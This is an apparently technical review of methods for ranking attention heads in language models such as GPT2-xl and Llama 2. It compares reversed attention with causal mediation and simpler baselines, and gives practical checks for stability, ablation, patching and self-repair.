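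| Question | GPT2-xl, causal mediation | GPT2-xl, reversed attention | Llama 2, causal mediation | Llama 2, reversed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's headquarters | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Country's capital | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Landmark's country | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Past tense | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Product's maker | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

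Causal mediation wins all six in GPT2-xl, and reversed attention wins five of six in Llama 2. With examples added, the number of wins for reversed attention out of six changes as follows:

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-J | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Across all 96 comparisons, reversed attention wins 59, causal mediation wins 35, and two are ties. Katz and Wolf conclude that reversed attention is the preferred method for natural questions "with few-shot prompting". That holds for five and ten examples, but with a single example, reversed attention wins only two of six questions in three of the four models.

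The table gives averages over the six questions to show how large the differences are. It also includes two orders that need neither gradients nor interventions, which are important for interpreting the results.

| Model and examples | Random | Late layers first | Forward attention, smallest norm first | Causal mediation | Reversed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl, none | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
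| GPT2-xl, 5 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| OPT-1.3B, none | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| OPT-1.3B, 5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-J, none | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J, 5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B, none | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Reversed attention clearly beats a random order in every row, which is probably the most solid result of the experiment. The norm of a head's reversed map carries information about which heads a model needs, even where another method is more informative.

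### Does it work best where the model can do the task?

Katz and Wolf attribute the pattern to the model's ability, with reversed attention being competitive when the model can do the task and causal mediation doing better when the model fails.

One can check this summary against the unpatched models' accuracies in the paper's attention patching experiment, which cover four of the in-context tasks in GPT2-xl and OPT-1.3B. The prompts in that experiment all had the same length within a task, so the accuracies are only approximate for the unmasking test. In 17 of the 32 combinations of model, task and number of examples, the model answered at least half the prompts correctly. Reversed attention did better than causal mediation in 13 of these, worse in three and equally well in one. In the other 15 combinations, causal mediation did better almost every time. The summary therefore holds up fairly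 well for these two models.

A model's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that reversed attention will beat causal mediation. In GPT-J without examples, causal mediation scored 0.72 on capitals against 0.53 for reversed attention, and 0.61 on past tenses against 0.35. A model that averages 0.72 over the whole restoration can presumably answer the question well when complete. Reversed attention scored higher on both questions in Llama 2, which is only slightly larger than GPT-J. Even with ten examples, causal mediation kept its lead in GPT-J on capitalizing, past tenses and choosing the middle word.

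Adding examples makes the model more accurate, but it also lengthens the prompt and changes what the heads do, such as linking each question to its answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effects of these other changes.

#### Heads that work against the answer

Llama 2's results on capitalizing words without examples may help explain why causal mediation does so well on tasks the model fails. The full model's accuracy was 0.40, yet the AUC for causal mediation was 0.52. Since the AUC is an average of accuracy as heads are switched back on, the model must have done much better with some heads still off than with all of them on.

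This can happen because causal mediation uses signed scores. Zeroing a head can lower or raise the probability of the right answer, and the last heads restored are those whose removal raises it. For much of the curve, the model therefore runs without the heads that work against the answer. The reversed attention norm has no sign, so a head that pushes strongly towards a wrong answer can have a large map and be restored early. On the capitalizing task, reversed attention scored only 0.16.

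This is an inference from the scores, since Katz and Wolf don't discuss it, but it would explain why causal mediation's advantage is greatest where the full model performs poorly. If it is right, the usefulness of a high AUC depends on the goal. A ranking that picks out a smaller, better model inside the full one might help someone improve the model, but it is of little use for learning which heads produce the model's actual behaviour.

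#### Where causal mediation breaks down

In Llama 2, much of reversed attention's lead comes from causal mediation's very low scores. With five examples, causal mediation averaged 0.20 on the natural questions, below the 0.26 of a random order. On the headquarters question without examples, it scored 0.03 in both directions, compared with 0.17 for a random order. On the capitals question, it scored 0.05 in both directions, compared with 0.31 for a random order.

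The ranking made by zeroing heads one at a time scores near the minimum whether heads are restored from the top of the list or the bottom. A ranking that was merely noisy should score about as well as a random order. The low scores suggest that the model needs some heads from each end of the list, so accuracy stays at zero until heads from both ends are restored. Zeroing heads one at a time apparently ranked some indispensable heads among the least useful.

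The same thing seems to happen in smaller models as the number of examples grows. On picking the adjective from three words, causal mediation scored 0.42 in OPT-1.3B with one example, 0.11 with five and 0.03 with ten, while a random order scored 0.24 with ten. In GPT2-xl, causal mediation scored 0.63, 0.15 and 0.40 on this task, while reversed attention was much steadier at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.36.

The crossover between the two methods comes partly from causal mediation getting worse as examples are added. On OPT-1.3B's natural questions, reversed attention's average barely moved between five and ten examples (0.45 to 0.44), while causal mediation's fell from 0.40 to 0.31. One possible reason is that zeroing a single head changes little once the examples have made the model confident, so noise determines how most heads are ranked. Michel and colleagues' removal experiment had a similar problem.

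CM2 did even worse, beating reversed attention in only three of the 96 comparisons on natural questions, counting whichever of its two directions scored higher. If Katz and Wolf left out the shuffled answers that Todd and colleagues used, these weak scores may be poor evidence about the original method. In practice, the claim that reversed attention is "competitive with causal mediation" means that it is competitive with zeroing heads one at a time.

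### The forward-attention baseline ran backwards

For completeness, Katz and Wolf also include a ranking by the norm of forward attention in their main tables. It does very badly. For GPT2-xl with five examples, it scored 0.05 on antonyms and 0.07 on capitals, below a random order on both.

These forward attention scores come from restoring the heads with the largest norms first. The appendix also reports results for restoring the smallest first, which often does far better. For Llama 2 on the capitalizing task with ten examples, largest first scored 0.05 and smallest first scored 0.61. The main tables show causal mediation in its better direction, which is defensible because CM1 gives the most useful heads the lowest scores. But this means forward attention is the only one of the three methods shown in its worse direction.

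The better direction changes the picture for Llama 2. Without examples, it beats reversed attention on three of the six natural questions:

| Question | Forward attention, largest first | Forward attention, smallest first | Reversed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's headquarters | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Country's capital | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Landmark's country | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
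| Past tense | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Product's maker | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

On average, reversed attention and forward attention perform about equally here, and forward attention needs no backward pass, target token or loss. With ten examples, reversed attention does better in all six comparisons. Across all four models and numbers of examples, it does better than this stronger baseline in 84 of 96 comparisons, worse in eight (six of them in Llama 2) and equally well in four.

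#### A possible role for attention sinks

Attention sinks may explain why the heads with the smallest forward norms should be restored first. Sink heads have large forward norms but often contribute nothing, and this order would leave them until the end.

Later work on other models makes this plausible. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by its average attention on the first token, then zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes clearly lowered accuracy.

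When many heads were pruned at once from Llama-3.1-8B, at a pruning ratio of 25%, removing the strongest sinks lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 0.673 to 0.631, while the better of two standard pruning criteria lowered it to 0.572. Removing the sinks caused a larger loss on MMLU alone, where accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524. Sink heads are therefore easier to remove than most, but some of them are useful.

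Sok and colleagues didn't test any of the models used in the unmasking experiment, including Llama 2, so the link remains an inference. The norm is also a crude way to find sinks, because a head that attends sharply to the previous token has the same large norm as one that attends sharply to the first token, and the previous-token head may be essential. That might be why unmasking the heads with the smallest norms first did no better than unmasking heads in random order in GPT2-xl with five examples (0.28 against 0.29).

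Reversed attention shrinks when a head's attention is saturated, and saturation also gives the head's forward map a large norm. Ranking heads by large reversed maps should therefore agree to some extent with the baseline of ranking them by small forward maps, because of the formula alone. Some of reversed attention's success could come from ranking heads with concentrated attention lower, which doesn't require a gradient. This can't be the main explanation in GPT2-xl, where the forward ranking barely helps, but it may explain much of the success in Llama 2.

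### Late layers first

Another order in the appendix is based only on which layer each head is in, restoring heads from the last layer to the first. On past tenses with five in-context examples in GPT2-xl, this order scored 0.49, compared with 0.34 for a random order, 0.65 for reversed attention and 0.68 for causal mediation. Layer order alone therefore achieved about half of reversed attention's advantage over a random order.

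Restoring late layers first helps much more in some models than in others. On the natural questions, it beat a random order in 7 of 24 comparisons in GPT2-xl, 1 of 24 in OPT-1.3B, 18 of 24 in GPT-J and 23 of 24 in Llama 2. With five examples in Llama 2, it averaged 0.40, twice the average for causal mediation.

A likely reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that late heads can still be useful when the early ones are missing. The token vectors that reach them contain the original words plus whatever the feed-forward blocks have added, so a late head can copy a word or a fact about it to the last token just before the model makes its prediction. If only the early heads are working, later feed-forward blocks may not be able to produce the right answer from the information those heads moved.

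Any ranking that tends to rank late heads highly will benefit from this effect, whether or not it picks the right heads within each layer. Reversed attention could do this, since its norms can differ in scale between layers. But it beats the depth order on every natural question in Llama 2, at every number of examples, so depth can't explain all of its score there. The tests lack a control ranking that takes as many heads from each layer as reversed attention does at every step, but chooses them at random within the layer. The gap between that ranking and reversed attention would show how well the norm distinguishes heads in the same layer.

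### What the scores measure and leave out

The test measures whether the top-ranked heads are enough to produce the right answer when all the others output zero. If a task needs a chain of ten heads, a ranking that puts nine of them at the top and the tenth near the bottom can score almost as badly as one that puts all ten near the bottom. A ranking that puts all ten in the middle would do much better, even though its average placement is worse.

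Zero may also be an unusual output for many heads, so the first part of each curve comes from a model in a very unnatural state. A good ranking might place a head early because later layers depend on its usual constant output, not because it carries information about this question. Replacing each masked head's output with its average instead of zero would reduce this problem. Katz and Wolf don't report an unmasking test that does this, so it is unclear whether the methods would still rank in the same order.

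The scores have no error bars. Katz and Wolf don't report repeating the test with another set of 25 prompts, or how many random orders went into the random baseline. The test sets also add noise. With 60 questions and an accuracy of 0.5, for example, the standard error is about 0.065. Averaging over the points of a curve doesn't remove this noise, because every point uses the same questions. Comparing two rankings on the same questions cancels part of it, but a lead such as 0.42 to 0.40 on capitals is still too small to mean much. In 17 of the 96 comparisons on natural questions, the two methods were within 0.03 of each other.

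Katz and Wolf acknowledge that they tried only a few alternatives and that causal mediation has many implementations. They say they wanted to show that the maps agree with an established method, not to develop a new way of locating components. They chose GPT-2 and OPT because earlier interpretability research had used them.

The comparison leaves out other gradient scores, which is its most important omission. The mask gradient would have been the natural one to include, because it estimates the effect of zeroing a head, and both causal mediation and the unmasking test zero heads. It can also keep its sign, so it could be used to rank heads by the estimated rise in loss when each is removed. Heads that make the answer less likely would then come last, as they do in causal mediation, without a separate run for every head. If this ranking did better than the reversed attention norm, there would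 be little reason to compute the maps just to rank heads.

Extrapolating these results to current models would be risky. The newest model tested, Llama 2, dates from 2023, and none of the four models shares keys and values between heads, unlike the three model families that Sok and colleagues studied. The results also differed sharply between GPT-J and Llama 2, which are similar in size.

As of early December 2026, no known later study has replicated the unmasking test or ranked heads by the norm of reversed attention. Related studies by Maka and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues use other gradient scores, and neither tests whether the heads with the largest reversed attention maps can do a task when the other heads are switched off.

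## Checking a ranking before relying on it

Anyone who ranks heads by reversed attention in a model that Katz and Wolf didn't test needs to check whether the ranking works there. Repeating the ranking on new prompts and comparing it with orders that don't use the gradient take the least computation, so it makes sense to start with those tests. Removing and patching the top heads takes longer but gives stronger evidence.

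### Repeating the ranking on fresh prompts

To measure a ranking's stability, researchers can rank the heads on two non-overlapping sets of prompts and count the heads that appear in both shortlists. In GPT2-xl, two random lists of 100 heads would share about eight (100 × 100 / 1,200), so an overlap of 15 would be poor and 80 would be good. A rank correlation over all 1,200 heads is less useful because it mostly reflects the order of heads that researchers don't plan to study.

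Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, checked how stable their head ranking was in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 448 query heads. They wanted to replace full attention in most heads with a kind that needs less computation, so they needed to know which heads the model uses to retrieve an item hidden in a long text. Their ranking from only six prompts had a rank correlation of 0.921 with one from 32 prompts, and the ranking barely changed after 12 prompts. The top heads also stayed much the same when the text was longer, although their exact positions shifted. These scores came from patching on a very uniform task, so six prompts may be too few for reversed attention norms. Tan and colleagues also warn that the 16-bit number format bf16 can give clearly different heads indistinguishable scores, while fp16 preserves the order.

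Positions near the cut-off are rarely reliable. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a bound for scores averaged over $n$ independent prompts. If no head's score has a noise level above $\nu$ (roughly a standard deviation), then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the averages of all $H$ heads lie within

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2H/\delta)}{n}}$$

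of their true values. A shortlist of $m$ heads is then exactly right if the true scores at positions $m$ and $m+1$ differ by more than $2\eta$. For 1,200 heads, 25 prompts and 95% confidence, the gap would have to be $1.86\nu$, and neighbouring heads almost never differ by that much. Li and colleagues use a different score, but the proof needs only independent prompts and scores without extreme outliers, so it can also cover averages of norms. The bound is conservative, and a shortlist can be mostly right without meeting it. Still, it is a good reason to treat the heads at positions 95 and 105 as tied.

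Testing whether a ranking is stable requires new prompts, because rerunning the same prompts with a new random seed is not enough. Even perfect agreement on new prompts shows only that the ranking is stable, not that it identifies the heads that matter, since ordering heads by layer number would also give the same list every time.

### Comparing it with orders that ignore the gradient

The next step is to compare the ranking with simpler orderings in the same test, on prompts that weren't used to make it. Katz and Wolf's results suggest three baselines: random order, late layers first, and order by forward attention norm, both largest first and smallest first.

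Each random set should have the same number of heads from each layer as the shortlist, for example six from layer 30 and two from layer 12. Tan and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They kept full attention in a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's heads, converted the rest and retrained the model. The table gives accuracy at retrieving a single item from texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Heads that keep full attention | Accuracy |
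|---|---|
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4% |
| Random, the same number in each layer | 87.1% |
| Highest-ranked in each layer | 91.1% |
| Highest-ranked in the whole model | 98.7% |

The best list beats unmatched random heads by 39 points. But when the ranking and random selection both take the same number of heads from every layer, the ranking's advantage is only 4 points. Some of the best list's larger advantage may come from how it distributes heads among layers. The paper doesn't report a random list with that same distribution, which would have shown how much.

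A single random set isn't enough, because it may happen to include an important head. With 99 random sets, a shortlist that was just another random set would do better than all of them about once in 100 times. Li and colleagues drew 120 layer-matched sets for each run.

### Removing and patching the top heads

Li and colleagues' main experiment is a good model for the next step because it tests sets of heads in two ways. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As. They measured the "count effect", which is the change in the difference between the logits of two arbitrary answer words when prompts have 150 Bs instead of 50. Neither word is the right answer, so the experiment tests what shifts the model's output toward one word or the other, not its accuracy.

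They first removed a set of heads by zeroing their outputs at the final token. If $\Delta$ is the count effect in the intact model and $\Delta'$ the effect after ablation, the share removed is

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta'|}{|\Delta|}$$

The absolute value penalises ablations that reverse the effect. If the effect went from 2.0 to −2.0, the share removed would be zero. The researchers then patched the unablated model, replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the other count, to see whether this reproduced the effect. A perfect match scores 1. Both tests are useful because ablation can destroy an effect just by disrupting the model, whereas patching scores well only if it moves the answer by the right amount in the right direction.

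To choose the heads, they first ranked Pythia-410M's 384 heads by direct contribution to the logit difference and kept the top 192. They then intervened on single heads to narrow these to 48. Finally, they built each set one head at a time, always adding the head that most improved the two scores for the whole set.

| Order of the Bs and Cs | Heads in the set | Effect removed | Effect removed by random heads | Patching score |
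|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% | 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% | 0.91 |
| Random | About 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% | 0.82 |

The sets also removed 61% to 84% of the effect on pairs of counts that were not used to choose them. They generalized much less well across answer words. A set chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect on "yes" and "no", but only 38% on "cat" and "dog". A set chosen with one kind of answer may therefore be wrong for another.

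To test whether the heads mattered in ordinary language, Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked which state had more support. The intact model was right 77.2% of the time. Removing eight heads chosen only on yes/no symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets matched by size and layer. Removing eight heads chosen on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points. Li and colleagues note that the heads chosen on symbol prompts may help the model weigh the reports or may just help it write "yes" or "no".

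In one follow-up test, they patched either where a head attended or what it copied, but not both. For representative heads in three of the four orders, patching only what the head copied scored 0.85 to 0.92, while patching only where it attended scored 0.12 to 0.35. Reversed attention measures sensitivity to where a head attends, so it could easily miss heads like these. The same test can show whether the top heads in a reversed attention ranking affect the answer through their attention patterns.

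### Heads that back each other up

Removing heads one at a time can greatly understate a head's importance when another head compensates for its absence. Suppose a model has to choose between two names. Head A adds 3.0 to the right name's logit lead, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0. Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 2.8 if A's output is missing. Removing A therefore lowers the lead only from 2.0 to 1.8.

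| Heads removed | Right name's lead | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | |
| A | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A and B | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Each head looks unimportant alone, but removing both makes the model choose the wrong name. The size of the interaction is the joint loss minus the two single losses, here 2.8. Testing every pair of GPT2-xl's heads would take 719,400 runs per prompt. Testing every pair in a shortlist of 20 takes only 190, but it can find this interaction only if both heads are on the shortlist. Li and colleagues screen heads one at a time before their joint search, so they could discard a pair like this before testing it.

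A gradient ranking can also miss A. If B makes up for A gradually, so that halving A's output makes B add 1.4, a small reduction in A changes the lead very little. The gradient includes this compensation, so A gets a low score. If B responds only after A has lost more than half its output, the gradient at A is large, and a gradient ranking can find A even though single ablation misses it. B looks unimportant in both cases.

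#### What self-repair looks like in real models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. They first saw it in GPT2-small on the name task, where later heads partly make up for the loss of the three name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally work against the copied name account for 39% of the repair. Other backup heads contribute through a different mechanism.

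McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution to the answer would do alone. They had expected at least as much damage, since ablation could also disrupt later layers. The model was trained without dropout, so it can't have learned to compensate by having parts disabled during training.

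Those experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a special task. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. An average over many prompts can therefore hide how much repair varies, including cases where it is strong or absent.

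Some of the repair requires no backup head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head that supports the answer usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and the head's direct contribution changes by $\Delta D$, the answer's logit changes by

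$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

when nothing else responds. With a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zeroing can change the scale especially strongly, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed during ablation.

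Repair can also come from later feed-forward blocks that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later block removes 0.7 of it, removing the head may also stop the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small effect is accurate, because 0.3 is all the head adds to the final logit.

This kind of cancellation seems to be common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. Each layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. The researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to ablation.

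Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they usually stay near the top of the ranking even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Their informal observations also suggest that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, have no backup. Ablation is least reliable for heads near the cut-off and for narrow tasks where repair is almost complete.

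Tan and colleagues kept later heads from compensating for each patched head by holding all later attention outputs at their normal values. They then removed several heads at once, in ranked order, without holding any outputs fixed. Removing about the top 1% of heads reduced retrieval accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while removing as many random heads left it nearly perfect. The random heads weren't matched to the top heads by layer, but the difference in accuracy is large.

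#### A second route to the answer

A model can also have a backup that appears only when it answers in a different way. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-4-26B, a model that reads images and text, two sample pictures with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small. The model then had to choose between a picture with the same pattern but new objects and one with familiar objects in a different pattern.

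The intact model chose the matching pattern every time when it answered directly. Zeroing the strongest head found by patching lowered its accuracy to 86.7%, and zeroing the strongest three lowered it to 50%, which is chance. But the model was still right 100% of the time with the same three heads zeroed when it wrote out its reasoning first, so the heads are necessary for the direct answer but not for solving the problem.

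The test used only 60 judgements per condition, but a fall from 100% to 50% is far too large to be noise. The heads' role is less certain, because Minegishi and colleagues found them by swapping the positions of the two candidate pictures and measuring the logits of "A" and "B". The strongest heads might therefore carry the answer's letter instead of the pattern. But zeroing the same three heads also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles without answer letters, by more than zeroing three random heads did.

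None of these three head studies ranked heads by reversed attention, so they are useful examples of careful testing but not evidence that large reversed attention maps identify the right heads.

### Signs of a bad ranking

If every head's reversed attention map is nearly blank on the same prompts, the model is probably confident in the target on those prompts. One can check by comparing each prompt's total norm with one minus the target's probability. It also helps to rank the heads again without the three prompts that have the largest totals. If the shortlist changes completely, those prompts determined most of it, and using log-odds as the loss should help. A single head whose map is faint on every prompt may instead have saturated attention.

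A ranking by norm may simply follow layer number, which a plot of norm against layer would show. Such a ranking can still be correct, since the important heads may really be in late layers. To check whether the norms add anything beyond layer number, one can shuffle the heads within each layer and repeat the unmasking test. If the shuffled ranking does just as well, the norms have identified useful layers but not which heads matter within them.

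If removing a top-ranked head changes nothing, accuracy may be too crude to show the effect, so the first thing to try is measuring the logit difference instead. If there is still no effect, later heads may have compensated. They should then contribute more to the answer after the ablation, and removing them as well should hurt the prediction much more. If neither happens, the head may be one that could help but currently doesn't, like the "tomato" head in GPT2-small. Forcing its attention onto the token with the most negative reversed attention entry should then improve the answer.

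Testing only the top of the list will miss low-ranked heads whose removal does harm. With a shortlist of 100 in GPT2-xl, one can divide the other 1,100 heads at random into 22 groups of 50 and remove one group at a time. If removing a group does serious damage, repeatedly splitting it in half will often lead to the head responsible, although backup heads can again hide it. Replacing that head's output with its average instead of zero shows whether the damage came from using an unnatural value. If the damage remains, the head may have saturated attention, or it may matter because of what it copies.

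Tan and colleagues' results suggest that dismissing low-ranked heads is risky, even after careful patching. Only 6.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's heads seemed critical for retrieval. But when the team kept full attention in the top 10% of heads instead of the top 25%, single-item retrieval fell from 98.7% to 89.1%, and retrieval among several similar items fell from 38.4% to 18.7%. They suggest that their scores may be incomplete or that retraining may have failed to preserve the model's abilities.

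### When to use reversed attention and when to intervene directly

Reversed attention is most useful for shortlisting heads in a model that has many, when the question is how changes in attention would affect a particular answer. Patching all of GPT2-xl's heads on 25 prompts takes 30,000 forward passes, while patching a shortlist of 100 takes 2,500. Testing every pair among the best 20 adds 4,750 passes. Maka and colleagues used gradients to shortlist heads, then tested those heads by forcing their attention.

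The shortlist should also include the top heads by mask gradient, which the same backward pass provides, to pick up heads with saturated attention. Mask gradients won't pick up idle backup heads, so a few heads outside the shortlist still need to be tested by removal.

For a small model, it is better to skip the shortlist and patch every head. GPT2-small has 144 heads, so this takes only 3,600 short runs on 25 prompts. In larger models, one can patch all the heads in a layer together, as Tan and colleagues did, and then test individual heads only in layers that have an effect. If 12 of GPT2-xl's 48 layers pass the first stage, this takes 348 runs per prompt instead of 1,200. This two-stage method can miss layers whose heads cancel each other's effects.

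Direct intervention is also the better choice before claiming that the model needs certain heads, or before removing or permanently changing them, because a mistake there is much worse than having to run extra forward passes. It is also better if the split test shows that the heads matter mainly through what they copy, because reversed attention doesn't measure that, even with a better loss or more prompts.
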